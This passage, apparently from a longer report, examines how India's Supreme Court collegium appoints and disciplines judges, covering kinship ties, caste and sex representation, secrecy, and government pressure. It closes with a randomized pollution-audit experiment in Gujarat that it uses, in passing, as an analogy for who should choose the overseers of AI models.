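Even if the thirteenfold figure were right, it would not prove that judges favour relatives, because judges' children may be better lawyers, or may have had better chances to become good ones. M.B. Lokur, a former Supreme Court judge, told ThePrint that growing up in a legal family gives people a head start, though not all of them succeed.

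Saurabh Kirpal, a senior advocate whose father was Chief Justice of India, said that when he wanted a job, he got his father to telephone a senior lawyer. He had excellent degrees from Oxford and Cambridge, but said they would have made no difference to the person hiring. He added that some senior lawyers pay beginners only 15,000 or 20,000 rupees, which must put off people without family money. If he is right, much of the advantage judges' children have arises about twenty years before a collegium considers them, so a collegium could choose strictly on merit and still appoint many of them.

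Sanjib Banerjee, a former chief justice of the Madras and Meghalaya High Courts, gives more direct evidence of favouritism. He told ThePrint that, as a member of a High Court collegium, he had resisted attempts to recommend the children of former judges. He said he succeeded at first, but the same names went through after he left. This is one man's opinion of candidates he had opposed, but unlike almost all of the collegium's other critics, he took part in the deliberations.

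None of the four counts includes data on how well judges perform, which would help to separate the explanations. If collegiums accept weaker candidates because of their family ties, judges with those ties should perform worse on average, and the Supreme Court might overturn their rulings more often.

As early as 2009, the Law Commission of India, which advises the government on law reform, wrote in *Reforms in the Judiciary* that a person with a close relative or well-wisher among the judges, senior advocates or politicians "stands a better chance of elevation". It added that less competent people sometimes became judges this way and that there was no shortage of examples, but it gave no figures.

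The commission also discussed "uncle judges". People now often use the phrase for nepotism in appointments, but the commission meant judges who sit in the High Court where they practised for decades and where their relatives and old colleagues still argue cases. It wanted such judges posted to other courts. ThePrint's figures suggest that the situation remains common. At least 24 of the 79 judges at Allahabad have children or other relatives who are lawyers, often in the same court. Kirpal went much further than the rules require by giving up practice from 2000 to 2003 and working for the United Nations in Geneva while his father was one of the country's top judges.

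Early in 2025, Indian media reported that senior judges were considering whether to discourage High Courts from recommending close relatives of judges. It is unclear whether the idea went any further. A ban would be easy to enforce but crude. It would have kept out Khanna, who published the first list of relatives, because his father was a judge of the Delhi High Court. His uncle was H.R. Khanna, the judge who dissented during the Emergency.

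### Caste and sex in the High Courts

Courts can also recruit from a narrow range of social backgrounds. India's constitution recognises three groups for affirmative action: the Scheduled Castes, who suffered under untouchability; the Scheduled Tribes; and the Other Backward Classes, a broad set of disadvantaged castes. The lower courts reserve posts for these groups, but the High Courts and the Supreme Court do not. The government told the Rajya Sabha (2025) that High Court candidates have had to state their social background since 2018, and that the official figures rely on what candidates report about themselves.

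The Mooknayak's *India's Judiciary Has a Diversity Problem* (2026) gives the most recent totals. Of 849 High Court judges appointed between 2018 and March 2026, 33 came from the Scheduled Castes (3.9%), 17 from the Scheduled Tribes (2.0%) and 104 from the Other Backward Classes (12.2%). In the 2011 census, the Scheduled Castes were about 17% of the population and the Scheduled Tribes about 9%. These groups are probably a smaller share of established lawyers than of the population, so the warning about base rates applies here too. But unlike with kinship, a shortage of candidates is itself a reason for concern here, because the Scheduled Castes and Tribes together make up about a quarter of the country.

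These figures also depend on definitions. In February 2026 the government gave Parliament a breakdown of 593 High Court judges appointed since 2021. Using the same reply, LiveLaw (2026) reported that about 73.5% of them were from upper castes, while The Wire (2026) reported nearly 80%. The higher figure counts everyone outside the three recognised groups as upper caste, while the lower one leaves the 37 judges from religious minorities out of that count.

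The Scheduled Castes' share of places appears to have risen recently. They had 8 of the 221 places on the court's first list (3.6%), according to ThePrint's *In a first, SC releases list disclosing proposed HC judges' ties* (2025), and 10 of the 93 on Gavai's (10.8%). Chance alone would rarely produce a rise that large. Gavai belongs to a Scheduled Caste himself, which may have contributed, but he and his colleagues chose from names that the High Courts put forward.

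Gavai does not seem to think the problem is solved. On 27 November 2026 he wrote to President Droupadi Murmu about the low representation of these groups and of minorities. *'One section favoured'* (The New Indian Express, 2026) reports his complaint that one group, which he did not name, made up less than 5% of the population but had secured a share of over 40%. *Why Are SCs, STs, OBCs, Minorities Missing From Collegium Picks?* (Sam, 2026) reports that he also asked for more diversity and accountability in the collegium. Gavai is a well-informed critic because he used to head the collegium, though he had more power to change it a year earlier.

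Women held 111 of 781 High Court judgeships (14%) on 1 July 2026, the same share as two years earlier, according to Supreme Court Observer's *14 percent of sitting judges in High Courts are women* (2026). The Punjab and Haryana High Court had 16 women, 29% of its bench, while five High Courts had none. Only 11 of the first 287 Supreme Court judges were women, according to CLPR's *India needs more women judges in the Supreme Court*. V. Mohana joined the Court in June 2026 and Sunita Agarwal in October, so three women now sit on it.

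### Did the collegium narrow the bench or inherit a narrow one?

Ministers may have chosen similar people, so none of this shows that the collegium is to blame. *From Executive Appointment to the Collegium System* (Chandra, Hubbard and Kalantry, 2018) tests this by comparing Supreme Court judges appointed before and after the system changed in 1993. It excludes judges appointed before 1970, many of whom had made their careers under British rule. The comparison covers 70 judges chosen by the government and 118 whom the collegium had chosen by March 2018.

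| Supreme Court judges appointed since 1970 | Before the collegium | Under the collegium |
|---|---|---|
| Former chief justice of a High Court | 53% | 86% |
| Had been a judge below the High Courts | 17% | 8% |
| Average age at appointment | 58.5 | 59.9 |
| Hindu | 79% | 84% |
| Scheduled Caste | 4% | 1% |
| Women | 1% | 4% |

The rise in former High Court chief justices is the strongest result. It remains when Chandra and colleagues allow for a steady trend, so it looks like a jump that came with the new system. The rise in judges' age could be part of a longer trend. The religious mix of judges hardly changed, and their spread across regions still roughly matched the population.

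The changes for caste and sex are too small to support strong conclusions. The Scheduled Caste figures represent three judges before 1993 and one after, and two more joined the court by 2021. *The marginalisation of backward classes in judicial appointments* (Shamshad, 2025) also finds that the representation of all three disadvantaged groups was not much different before 1993. The bench therefore seems to have already been narrow in caste when the collegium began, and to have remained so under it.

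Chandra and colleagues are more critical of the collegium's record on women. They expected many more women on the Supreme Court because women's share of lawyers in Delhi rose from 8.1% in the 1980s to 22% in the 1990s. This criticism may be premature. By their figures, the average judge chosen by the collegium had spent 22 years as a lawyer and 14 on a High Court, so someone who started out in 1991 would be due to reach the Supreme Court in about 2027. Most of the judges in the study entered the profession before 1982, when there were few women to choose from. The growth in women lawyers should already have reached the High Courts, where women were 16% of the judges appointed between 2021 and January 2026. That share is below Delhi's 22% but above the 12% of new lawyers in Uttar Pradesh who were women around 2000.

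The next ten years will be a better test, but the preference for High Court chief justices could make it harder to pass. Chandra and colleagues identified 242 people who had served as chief justices since 1993, and only 12 were women. Even if the collegium had promoted all 12, women would have made up barely a tenth of its choices for the Supreme Court. It promoted a quarter of the women and 36% of the men, but with so few women that difference could be chance. The collegium also chooses the chief justices, so it can't blame others for the shortage of women among them.

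The preference for chief justices appears in no statute. The legal scholar Abhinav Chandrachud, grandson of a former Chief Justice, inferred it and several other unwritten criteria from interviews and the careers of past judges. *By Appointment Only* (2014), The Caravan's review of his book *The Informal Constitution*, lists them. Under the collegium, nobody had reached the Supreme Court before the age of 55, and candidates nearly always had to be chief justice of a High Court. The collegium cared more about regional spread than about caste, sex or religion, and it kept to two or three judges from any one High Court at a time.

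Such rules have some merit, because a collegium that mostly promotes senior chief justices has less room to choose a friend or a nephew, and because the government's attacks on the courts in the 1970s began when it ignored seniority. A less obvious drawback of the age rule is that a judge who joins the Supreme Court at 60 has only five years before retirement, which is little time to gain the seniority needed to preside over important cases.

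Unwritten rules are also easy to drop without explanation. *4 Supreme Court judges hail from Allahabad High Court* (Pratap, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the number of Supreme Court judges from that court rose to four, while seven High Courts had none. The collegium had passed over three chief justices who were more senior and gave no reasons. Even the reasons it has published reveal little about its criteria. CLPR's *Submission to Special Rapporteur on Independence of Lawyers and Judges* (2026) describes the references to "merit" and "integrity" in the collegium's resolutions as largely generic.

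The collegium inherited a bench with few women and few judges from disadvantaged castes and did little to change that, but it narrowed the range of judges' career backgrounds itself. Chandra and colleagues acknowledge that comparing the collegium with selection by ministers doesn't directly show how a mixed commission would have done, though they suggest that appointing more women may require "outside influence".

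### The backgrounds of the judges who choose

The court kept no public record of the collegium's membership over time, so Tripathy reconstructed the membership from retirement dates and interviews with 20 former members, seven of them former Chief Justices.

Between 1993 and September 2021, 71 judges sat in the group that selects Supreme Court judges. Four were women, and three had risen through the lower courts. The government had chosen one of those three for the Supreme Court before 1993. Judges from Maharashtra, the state that includes Mumbai, took part in half of the 144 appointments, and judges from Delhi took part in 40%. Twenty of India's 36 states and territories had no judge in the group during this period.

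Two judges from Delhi reached the Supreme Court before 1993 and 15 afterwards, an increase Tripathy credits to the collegium. Chandra and colleagues also find an increase, but it isn't large enough to rule out chance. The Delhi High Court has existed only since 1966, so the number would probably have risen somewhat under any system.

It is harder to show that members choose people like themselves. The collegium appointed nine judges from disadvantaged castes, six of them when at least one member came from such a caste. Tripathy thinks these members' presence helped, but groups with such a member made about half of all appointments, so six is not far from what chance would give. K.G. Balakrishnan, the first Chief Justice from a Scheduled Caste, took part in 29 appointments, more than anyone else, and none of those judges was from a Scheduled Caste. The women in the collegium never took part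 in choosing another woman, but they took part in only 16 appointments, and at the collegium's usual rate of appointing women, one of those would have gone to a woman.

Tripathy's account of how seniority rules exclude people is more convincing. Judges from the lower courts reach the High Courts later in life than lawyers do. Few then have time to become chief justice of a High Court, and in January 2023 none of the 25 chief justices had come from the lower courts. A preference for chief justices in Supreme Court appointments therefore excludes nearly all judges from the lower courts, even if no one on the collegium is biased against them. Women who reached the collegium had joined the Supreme Court at 60 on average, two years later than the men, and so spent less time on the collegium.

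The present collegium is more varied than most. Supreme Court Observer's *Members of the Supreme Court Collegium* (2026) lists its members since June 2026 as Chief Justice Surya Kant and Justices Vikram Nath, B.V. Nagarathna, M.M. Sundresh and P.S. Narasimha. Sundresh comes from the Other Backward Classes, and Narasimha joined the court directly from legal practice. Nagarathna is due to become India's first woman Chief Justice in September 2027, less than five weeks before she has to retire.

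## Secrecy, dissent and government pressure in the collegium's record

Evidence of how the collegium reached its decisions, and how often the government got them changed, comes from the collegium's resolutions, a few known dissents and some official letters, rather than from counts of who became a judge. This evidence is patchy because the judges decide what to release.

### What the judges have published

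For the collegium's first 24 years, outsiders usually learned of its choices from the government's appointment notices or from leaks. In October 2017 the judges resolved to publish their recommendations with reasons. The law professor Veeresha measures later collegiums against that promise. Resolutions have appeared on the court's website ever since, but their level of detail has depended on who was Chief Justice.

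The collegium published its fullest statements under D.Y. Chandrachud, Chief Justice from late 2022 to late 2024. Supreme Court Observer's *The Union Government cleared 96 percent names recommended by CJI Gavai-led Collegium* (2025) says they were often four pages long and explained how region and social background had influenced the choice. In January 2023 his collegium also published the government's objections to several candidates alongside its own replies, giving the public a rare chance to compare the two sides' reasons. Officials had objected to Saurabh Kirpal, the son of a former Chief Justice, because he was openly gay and his partner was a Swiss citizen. They had objected to R. John Sathyan, a lawyer in Madras, over old social media posts, one of them about Prime Minister Narendra Modi. The collegium rejected both sets of objections.

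Under Sanjiv Khanna the collegium's resolutions shrank to a single page, and under B.R. Gavai to a single paragraph with almost nothing about the candidate. In August 2026 Ujjal Bhuyan, a sitting Supreme Court judge, observed that the last three resolutions on promotions to his court gave no reasons. *Collegium not giving reasons is disservice to judges* (Waje, 2026) reports his view that this secrecy lets unsuitable people become judges, including some whose opinions conflict with the constitution.

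Khanna's court also made the largest single release, in May 2025, so disclosure did not decline steadily. Supreme Court Observer's *What's new in the Supreme Court's latest transparency initiative?* (2025) reports that the list of candidates' castes and judicial relatives was new, though it covered only the High Courts. A form for appraising High Court judges was also new. It records, among other things, how often a judge has ruled for the state and how often for the income tax department. A collegium could use those counts either to avoid judges who always side with the government or to select them, and the form does not specify which use is intended. The release also included voluntary declarations of assets from 21 of the court's 33 judges. The specimen letters from the Chief Justice to the law minister were labelled "confidential", although their wording nearly matched resolutions that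 the court had been posting online for years.

A serious argument for short resolutions is that complaints about a sitting judge are untested, so publishing the reason for passing someone over could ruin a reputation without a hearing. Supreme Court Observer's *ACJ Sharma controversy* (2026) accepts this argument but adds that readers will infer reasons anyway from the order of events. The argument also justifies silence only about doubts over candidates who were passed over. It doesn't explain why the collegium cannot describe the merits of the people it chose.

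### The names that changed after a retirement

The 2017 promise applied only to final recommendations, and within 15 months this proved to be a large gap. On 12 December 2018 the five-member collegium under Chief Justice Ranjan Gogoi chose two High Court chief justices, Pradeep Nandrajog and Rajendra Menon, for the Supreme Court. It did not publish the decision. One of the five, Madan Lokur, retired at the end of the month, and Arun Mishra took his place. On 10 January 2019 the new collegium recommended Dinesh Maheshwari and Sanjiv Khanna instead, and the government appointed both within a week. More than 30 High Court judges were senior to Khanna.

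The judges have given two explanations. In the January resolution, the collegium wrote that the court's winter vacation had prevented it from completing the necessary consultations, and that additional material, which it did not describe, had since become available. Gogoi later wrote in his memoir, *Justice for the Judge* (2021), that the December choices had allegedly leaked and that he had put them on hold. Lokur said after retiring that he was disappointed the court had never published the December decision.

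Anjali Bhardwaj, a transparency campaigner, used India's Right to Information Act to request the records of the 12 December meeting. The Supreme Court turned her down in December 2022. It held that the public is entitled only to a final resolution that all the members have drawn up and signed, and that the meeting had not produced one. Yet the collegium's January resolution had referred to "certain decisions" taken at that meeting.

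The new group may have had good grounds for reopening the choice, since a careful body should look again if serious evidence about a candidate turns up. But the 2022 ruling would also protect a collegium that waited for an awkward colleague to retire and then voted again, and outsiders could not tell which had happened. This resembles reviewer shopping, where the public sees the last verdict but not the earlier one.

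Khanna's later record counts against the worst suspicion, that the switch was meant to produce a docile judge. In February 2024 he and four other judges, all chosen by the collegium, struck down electoral bonds, a scheme for anonymous political donations that Modi's government had introduced. As Chief Justice he released more information about appointments than any of his predecessors.

The collegium has also dropped at least two High Court candidates without giving a public reason. The Leaflet describes one whose appointment the collegium had wanted to speed up in August 2018, but whose name it recalled on 16 January 2019. The collegium repeated its recommendation of another candidate, named Paul, in March 2021 and dropped him that August.

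### Justice Nagarathna's dissent

On 25 August 2025 the collegium under Gavai recommended two High Court chief justices, Alok Aradhe and Vipul Pancholi, for the Supreme Court. The press soon reported that B.V. Nagarathna, then the only woman on the court, had dissented on Pancholi. According to those reports, she wrote that his appointment would be "counter-productive" and pointed to the confidential reasons for his earlier transfer from the Gujarat High Court to Patna. The court has neither confirmed the reports nor published the dissent. The government announced both appointments on 27 August.

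Of the five judges whom Gavai's collegium sent to the Supreme Court, only Pancholi is in line to become Chief Justice, in October 2031. Collegiums do consider who will later become Chief Justice. A few months earlier, Khanna's collegium had recommended Joymalya Bagchi partly because he would be the first Chief Justice from the Calcutta High Court since 2013.

Nagarathna could not have stopped the appointment alone. Under the Supreme Court's 1998 opinion, the Chief Justice should drop a candidate if two members object strongly and for good reasons, but she was only one member. The same opinion requires members to put their views in writing and the Chief Justice to send them to the government. If the judges followed that rule, the government had her objections before it made the appointment, but the public, whom judges are supposed to protect from the government, still has not seen them.

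The vote also gave the government an unusual chance to refuse Pancholi. A reiteration binds the government only when the collegium is unanimous, so ministers could have sent his name back and, if Nagarathna had held to her view, lawfully refused him. They appointed him in two days, while leaving names the collegium had reiterated pending for years. Ministers may have liked the candidate, or they may just treat Supreme Court appointments as urgent, since they had cleared three other names for the court within five days that May.

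In the collegium's defence, four experienced judges disagreed with her, and they may have been right. Nobody has made a public finding against Pancholi, and he cannot easily answer a document he is not supposed to discuss. But the court could publish the four-to-one vote without publishing the allegations, and that would harm him less than the leaks did.

### Delay, and appointing only part of a list

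Ministers can leave a candidate waiting indefinitely, and they can appoint some people from a list while ignoring others. Bar and Bench's *CJI Gavai drew the line, the government crossed it* describes four lawyers whom ministers left waiting, and Kirpal was a fifth.

| Candidate | High Court | Collegium's recommendation | Reiteration | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saurabh Kirpal | Delhi | November 2021 | January 2023 | Still waiting in September 2026 |
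| Aditya Sondhi | Karnataka | 2021 | Early 2022 | Withdrew |
| R. John Sathyan | Madras | February 2022 | January 2023 | Went back to his practice |
| Shwetasree Majumdar | Delhi | August 2024 | None reported | Withdrew in 2025 |
| Rajesh Datar | Bombay | September 2024 | None reported | Withdrew in 2025 |

Datar was first on a list of four. After about ten months the government appointed the other three and said nothing about him. It had already done the same to Majumdar, appointing the two men the collegium had recommended with her.

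Splitting a list does harm even if the delayed candidate is eventually appointed, because a lawyer who was first on the list but joins a year late ranks below everyone appointed in the meantime. Seniority can decide who later helps choose the High Court's new judges. When the collegium repeated Sathyan's name, it asked the government to process his file first to protect his seniority, but the government swore in others from Madras while he waited.

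Kirpal's case is the best known, but the government caused only part of the delay. The Delhi High Court recommended him in October 2017, and the Supreme Court's judges took four years to approve him, putting off the decision three times. The government took another year to return the file, and has held it since the collegium repeated its recommendation.

The New Indian Express' *25 Collegium recommendations for appointing HC judges pending with govt* (2026) reports that 25 names were waiting for government approval in September 2026, considerably fewer than in the recent past, and that all but three were fairly new. At that point 304 of the 1,122 High Court posts were empty. Appointing all 25 people would still have left 279 posts vacant, so delay after the collegium's decision directly explains only a small part of the shortage. However, the count leaves out candidates who gave up, such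 as Sondhi and Datar.

Clearance rates are an unreliable measure of government interference. By the week Gavai retired, the government had cleared 95 of the 98 names from his collegium (97%), compared with 85% under Chandrachud and 76% under Khanna. These rates partly measure speed, because a name sent up in a Chief Justice's last month has little time to clear. During Gavai's tenure, the government appointed at least 17 people whom earlier collegiums had recommended. Gavai's high rate also does not prove that the government had stopped interfering. Supreme Court Observer suggests that ministers may have wanted to fill vacancies, or that the collegium may have been recommending people it expected ministers to accept. In the second case, the government would have had more influence than before, but there would be less evidence of it.

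Supreme Court Observer's *24 percent of names proposed by Khanna Collegium for HC elevation* (2025) covers the 51 people whom Khanna's collegium recommended for the High Courts. Seven came from religious minorities within the general category or the Other Backward Classes, and the government had appointed three of them by early May 2025. It had appointed 36 of the other 44. A gap this large against minority candidates would arise by chance only about one time in twenty. The numbers are small, and officials may have cleared some of the remaining four later, but the gap is wide enough to justify asking the government for its reasons, which it rarely gives.

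The judges have protested but done little else. In November 2023 a bench led by Sanjay Kishan Kaul called the government's selective appointments "troublesome", according to WebJosh's *SC to hear on Monday pleas alleging delay by Centre*. Gavai said in June 2025 that the government could not pick and choose. Within weeks it passed over Datar, and the collegium made no public objection. Its restraint is understandable, since a fight that stopped all appointments would hurt litigants in courts already short of judges.

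### Transfers and revived names

Ministers can also ask the collegium to change its mind. In August 2025 it proposed moving Justice Atul Sreedharan from Madhya Pradesh to Chhattisgarh, where he would have been senior enough to help choose new judges. In October it sent him to Allahabad instead, where he would rank seventh and probably never help choose them. The Wire's *Supreme Court collegium says decision on judge transfer modified* (2025) quotes the collegium's resolution, which attributes the change to "reconsideration sought by the government". The collegium had never published such an admission before.

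It did not say why the government wanted the change. Earlier that year, Sreedharan's bench had ordered the police to open a case against a state minister over remarks about a Muslim army officer. The order may have had nothing to do with the transfer, and Supreme Court Observer's *A tale of a transfer* (2025) contains no proof of a link. The article also reports a more direct claim from Lokur, the judge whose retirement preceded the 2019 switch. Lokur wrote that the government had asked the collegium to move Justice S. Muralidhar out of Delhi because of a judgment, and that he and later another member, A.K. Sikri, had opposed it. Both had retired when the collegium recommended the move in February 2020. The government issued the transfer order on the day Muralidhar criticised the Delhi police for not opening cases against three ruling-party politicians.

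During the Emergency of the 1970s, ministers could transfer judges without the agreement of other judges. If Lokur is right, they later had to persuade a committee of judges first, and two of its members refused to agree for as long as they served. This gave judges some protection, but it depended on who was on the committee.

The government can even win approval for candidates whom the collegium has rejected. While Chandrachud led it, the collegium approved two people it had earlier rejected, after the government asked for "positive reconsideration", according to ThePrint's *2 of 8 names cleared for HC judgeship were rejected*. ThePrint's *CJI Gavai's Collegium clears names for Rajasthan, Allahabad & Delhi HCs* reports that Gavai's collegium likewise approved people whom Khanna's had refused, after the government returned their files. Ministers cannot propose names of their own, but they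 can try again with one that a High Court has proposed, and a new Chief Justice gives them another chance.

The collegium sometimes resists government pressure. The journalist Anand reports that in July 2025 it again rejected a candidate for the Delhi High Court whose name the government kept sending back, even though the government's own Intelligence Bureau had advised against him or her. ThePrint's *SC collegium bows to Modi govt, withdraws Bose's name* describes a round in 2018 when the collegium gave in to the government and withdrew Aniruddha Bose's name for chief justice of the Delhi High Court, but repeated its recommendation of K.M. Joseph for the Supreme Court. As chief justice in Uttarakhand, Joseph had overturned Modi's imposition of direct rule on that state. The government appointed him that August, but ranked him below two judges whom the collegium had recommended months after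 him.

### Who decides now?

Hindustan Times' *Recommended, reiterated, rearranged* (October 2026) argues that judges now only recommend judges and somebody else decides. Sreedharan's transfer fits that description, as do the cases of Sondhi and Sathyan, neither of whom became a judge even after the collegium repeated its recommendation. But the claim is too broad, because most of the people the collegium recommends become judges, and Joseph reached the Supreme Court against the government's wishes. The judges still decide who can be considered, while the government can block candidates with few consequences for itself, at least in the High Courts.

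Justice Dipankar Datta of the Supreme Court reached a similar view a month earlier, in a case about India's Election Commission. A 2023 law gave the government the dominant say in choosing the commission, which supervises the elections that the government has to fight. The government's lawyer defended the law by pointing out that judges have the predominant say in choosing judges. If the courts accepted this defence, the collegium would become a precedent for letting the overseen choose their overseers, and AI companies could make the same argument.

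Datta rejected the comparison. *Judges appointing judges is a myth* (Choudhury, 2026) quotes his reply that state governments, ministers and intelligence agencies all take part before the President makes an appointment. This is also the collegium's best answer to the charge that it is accountable to no one. But *Hope Present Collegium Makes Proper Choices In Future* (Shrivastava, 2026) reports that Datta complained in the same ruling that the government's selective acceptance of names had become the norm and that the collegium was avoiding a confrontation. The government's part in the process is a useful check when officials state their objections and the judges answer them, as in January 2023. But when officials do not act on a file, nobody can tell whether they have found a real problem or dislike the candidate's politics.

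### The procedure that nobody has finished

A revised Memorandum of Procedure could have settled much of this. After striking down the NJAC, the Supreme Court ordered a revision that would set eligibility criteria, make the process more open and perhaps create a secretariat to handle complaints about candidates. The government insisted on drafting it, the collegium disagreed with the draft, and the two have been deadlocked ever since. One open question is whether the memorandum should include a rule that a reiteration binds the government. The court's May 2025 description of High Court appointments includes that rule, but the matching description for Supreme Court appointments does not.

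Even supporters of the collegium want the revision finished. *Collegium System Is The Best, But Needs Accountability* (Shrivastava, 2025) reports that Vikas Singh, the president of the Supreme Court Bar Association, called the collegium the best available system in a November 2025 speech, and in the same speech asked for the memorandum to be finished and for more accountability.

A petition now asks the Supreme Court to order that the procedure for appointing judges be finalised, after a delay for which the court is partly responsible. Bakshi (2026), in *Justice Narasimha Recuses From Plea Seeking To Finalise MoP For Judges' Appointments*, reports that Justice P.S. Narasimha, a member of the collegium, withdrew from the case on 2 November 2026 because he had appeared in the NJAC litigation as a government lawyer. Hindustan Times' *Supreme Court seeks Centre's response on delay in finalising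 judges' appointment procedure* (2026) reports that on 18 November the court asked for replies from the government and from its own Secretary General.

A 2018 petition asks the court to set deadlines for the government. LiveLaw's *Supreme Court Agrees To List Plea To Fix Timeline For Centre* (2026) reports that the court agreed in September 2026 to schedule the petition, which it had not heard since December 2023, when Kaul retired. The court, not ministers, caused that gap, because it controls its own calendar.

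### Judges investigating a judge

Under the in-house procedure for disciplining judges, the Chief Justice of India can ask a judge to answer a complaint and then appoint three judges to establish the facts. If they find serious misconduct, the Chief Justice can urge the judge to resign, stop the judge's work and inform the President and the Prime Minister, but cannot dismiss the judge. The police also need the Chief Justice's permission to open a criminal case against a sitting judge of the higher courts, under a 1991 ruling that LawStreet Journal cites.

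The biggest recent test began on the night of 14 March 2025, when firefighters called to a fire at the Delhi home of Justice Yashwant Varma, then a judge of the Delhi High Court, found burnt and half-burnt 500-rupee notes in a storeroom. Varma denied wrongdoing. A week after the fire, Chief Justice Khanna appointed two High Court chief justices and another High Court judge to investigate, and had Varma's judicial work taken away, according to the Supreme Court of India's *Press Release dated March 22, 2025* (2025). Bar and Bench's *CJI Sanjiv Khanna sends inquiry report on Justice Yashwant Varma* reports that the court also published a preliminary report and Varma's response, which it had never done before in such a case.

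The three judges finished on 3 May, after six weeks. They found that the cash had been there and that Varma had offered no plausible explanation. Khanna sent their report to the President and the Prime Minister. The court did not officially publish it, and the public learned its contents from the press, including Verdictum's *Bundles Of Cash Found; No Plausible Explanation Has Been Offered*. The procedure allowed no further steps. Varma had moved back to the Allahabad High Court, where he remained a judge without cases for about a year.

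Parliament took over in August 2025, when the Speaker of its lower house appointed a Supreme Court judge, a High Court chief justice and a senior lawyer to a statutory inquiry. Varma resigned on 10 April 2026, before they had finished, so Parliament could no longer remove him. The Speaker asked them to complete the inquiry anyway, according to Hindustan Times' *After Justice Varma's resignation, LS Speaker asked panel to complete probe* (2026). Their 126-page report, which became public on 12 August, found all three charges proved: possession of unexplained cash, failure to preserve evidence and misleading explanations. When a lawyer asked whether there had been more than 500,000 rupees, a police witness said that figure was "too small". Thyagarajan's *Allegations against Justice Yashwant Varma proven* notes that the committee had no direct evidence that Varma personally removed the money.

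The case partly vindicates the in-house procedure. Three judges investigated a colleague quickly and found against him, and a second committee, appointed by a politician, agreed with them. But the complaint reached the Chief Justice because of a fire, with firefighters and police as witnesses, so the judges could hardly have ignored it. The case is weak evidence of how they treat complaints that arrive privately.

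Calls to prosecute Varma continued after he resigned from the bench. LiveLaw reports that the Supreme Court dismissed a petition for a criminal case against him on 7 August 2026. After the parliamentary report came out five days later, the Campaign for Judicial Accountability and Reform, a pressure group, called on the authorities to open a case, according to The Wire's *CJAR calls for registration of FIR against Justice Yashwant Varma*.

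A dispute in Rajasthan that same August began privately, when Justice Sandeep Mehta of the Supreme Court wrote three letters to Chief Justice Surya Kant accusing the acting chief justice of the Rajasthan High Court, Sanjeev Prakash Sharma, of misusing his administrative powers. Surya Kant replied on 26 August, after more than three weeks, that established mechanisms would examine the matter and that allegations were not findings. By then the letters had reached the press. Lawyers in Rajasthan went on strike, and on 31 August the collegium recommended a new chief justice for the court, which had lacked a permanent one for 11 months. Its resolutions did not mention the allegations. Sharma was due to retire on 26 September, which left less than four weeks to investigate him as a sitting judge.

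## Experiments and statistical studies on who picks the overseer

A single case from the collegium's record, such as the inquiry by three judges into their colleague Justice Varma, cannot show how investigators chosen by someone else would have handled the same complaint. Finding out requires comparing overseers who differ in who chose them and in as little else as possible. Such comparisons are rare, and the best is an experiment on pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Four other studies, two of them about South Asian judges, use weaker methods on closely related questions.

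### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, factories in Gujarat that could cause heavy pollution have had to file a yearly environmental audit with the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. The state's High Court imposed the system after farmers sued over industrial waste in an irrigation canal, according to *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), a brief from 3ie, which supports evaluations of development policy. Each factory hired and paid its own auditor. The auditor had to visit three times a year, measure the pollution in the factory's waste water and chimney gases, and report to both the factory and the Board.

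An audit firm could not serve the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the Board could strike off auditors who filed false reports, but these safeguards did not work. Plants and auditors said a report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees (about $200 to $300), while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost roughly 40,000. At those prices, some auditors can't have taken all the readings they reported.

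Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the Board to test a different system in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Their experiment covered 473 small and medium-sized plants, most of them textile factories, around Gujarat's two largest cities, Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly assigned 233 plants to new rules for 2009 and 2010, while the other 240 kept choosing and paying their own auditors.

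Under the new rules, the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept the choice. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit. Engineering colleges re-measured a random fifth of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the colleges'. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

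Near the end of the second year, the colleges also re-measured pollution at some of the plants under the old rules, whose auditors did not expect it. This gave the researchers two readings from the same chimney or outlet, one of them taken by someone with no reason to favor the plant.

At plants that chose their own auditors, the auditors' readings differed widely from the re-checks. The legal limit for suspended particles from a boiler was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Auditors reported that 93% of plants were within the limit and that 73% were between three quarters of the limit and the limit itself. The re-checks found 59% of plants over the limit and only 19% in that range. The auditors seem to have picked numbers low enough to pass but not so low that they looked odd. Some plants were much cleaner than their auditors reported, presumably because inventing a figure was cheaper than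 measuring one.

The table combines all the air and water pollutants, using estimates from Duflo and colleagues. The last column corresponds to the chance, in the earlier worked example, that an approved AI model is unsafe. Its figures are based on the assumption that auditors never reported a clean reading as dirty.

| Rules | Within the limit, by re-check | Within the limit, by auditor | Share of auditors' passes that were wrong |
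|---|---|---|---|
| Plant chooses and pays the auditor | 56% | 85% | 34% |
| New rules | 62% | 67% | 8% |

False reports of compliance fell by about 80%. Some fabrication probably continued, since auditors under the new rules still reported readings in the narrow band below the particle limit for 39% of plants, but only 14% had such readings when re-checked.

Plants under the new rules also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations in a separate survey about six months after the last audits. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary from the research network that ran the project, calls this a 28% reduction. The result is statistically significant but less certain than the one on reporting. Nearly all of the difference was in water pollution, and part of it came from extremely high readings at a few plants under the old rules. When the researchers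 capped the top 1% of readings, the effect fell to 0.11 standard deviations. They argue that the extreme readings were genuine, because those plants had records of violations and high readings for other pollutants too. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed.

The dirtiest plants did most of the cleaning up, and they had the most to fear from an honest report. When the Board's own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, the Board warned the plant of closure or cut off its utilities over 70% of the time. For readings less than 1.5 times the limit, it did so less than 10% of the time. Accurate audits seem to have changed what plants did only where the regulator was likely to act on them.

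### How much was due to random assignment?

The experiment cannot separate the effects of the individual changes, because every plant under the new rules got all of them. Duflo and colleagues acknowledge this and explain that they had too few plants to test each change separately. They also doubt that the changes would work alone. A randomly assigned, well-paid auditor who did not fear re-checks could still take the fee and invent the readings. Re-checks without random assignment would leave auditors with a reason to be known as lenient, because plants would still hire them.

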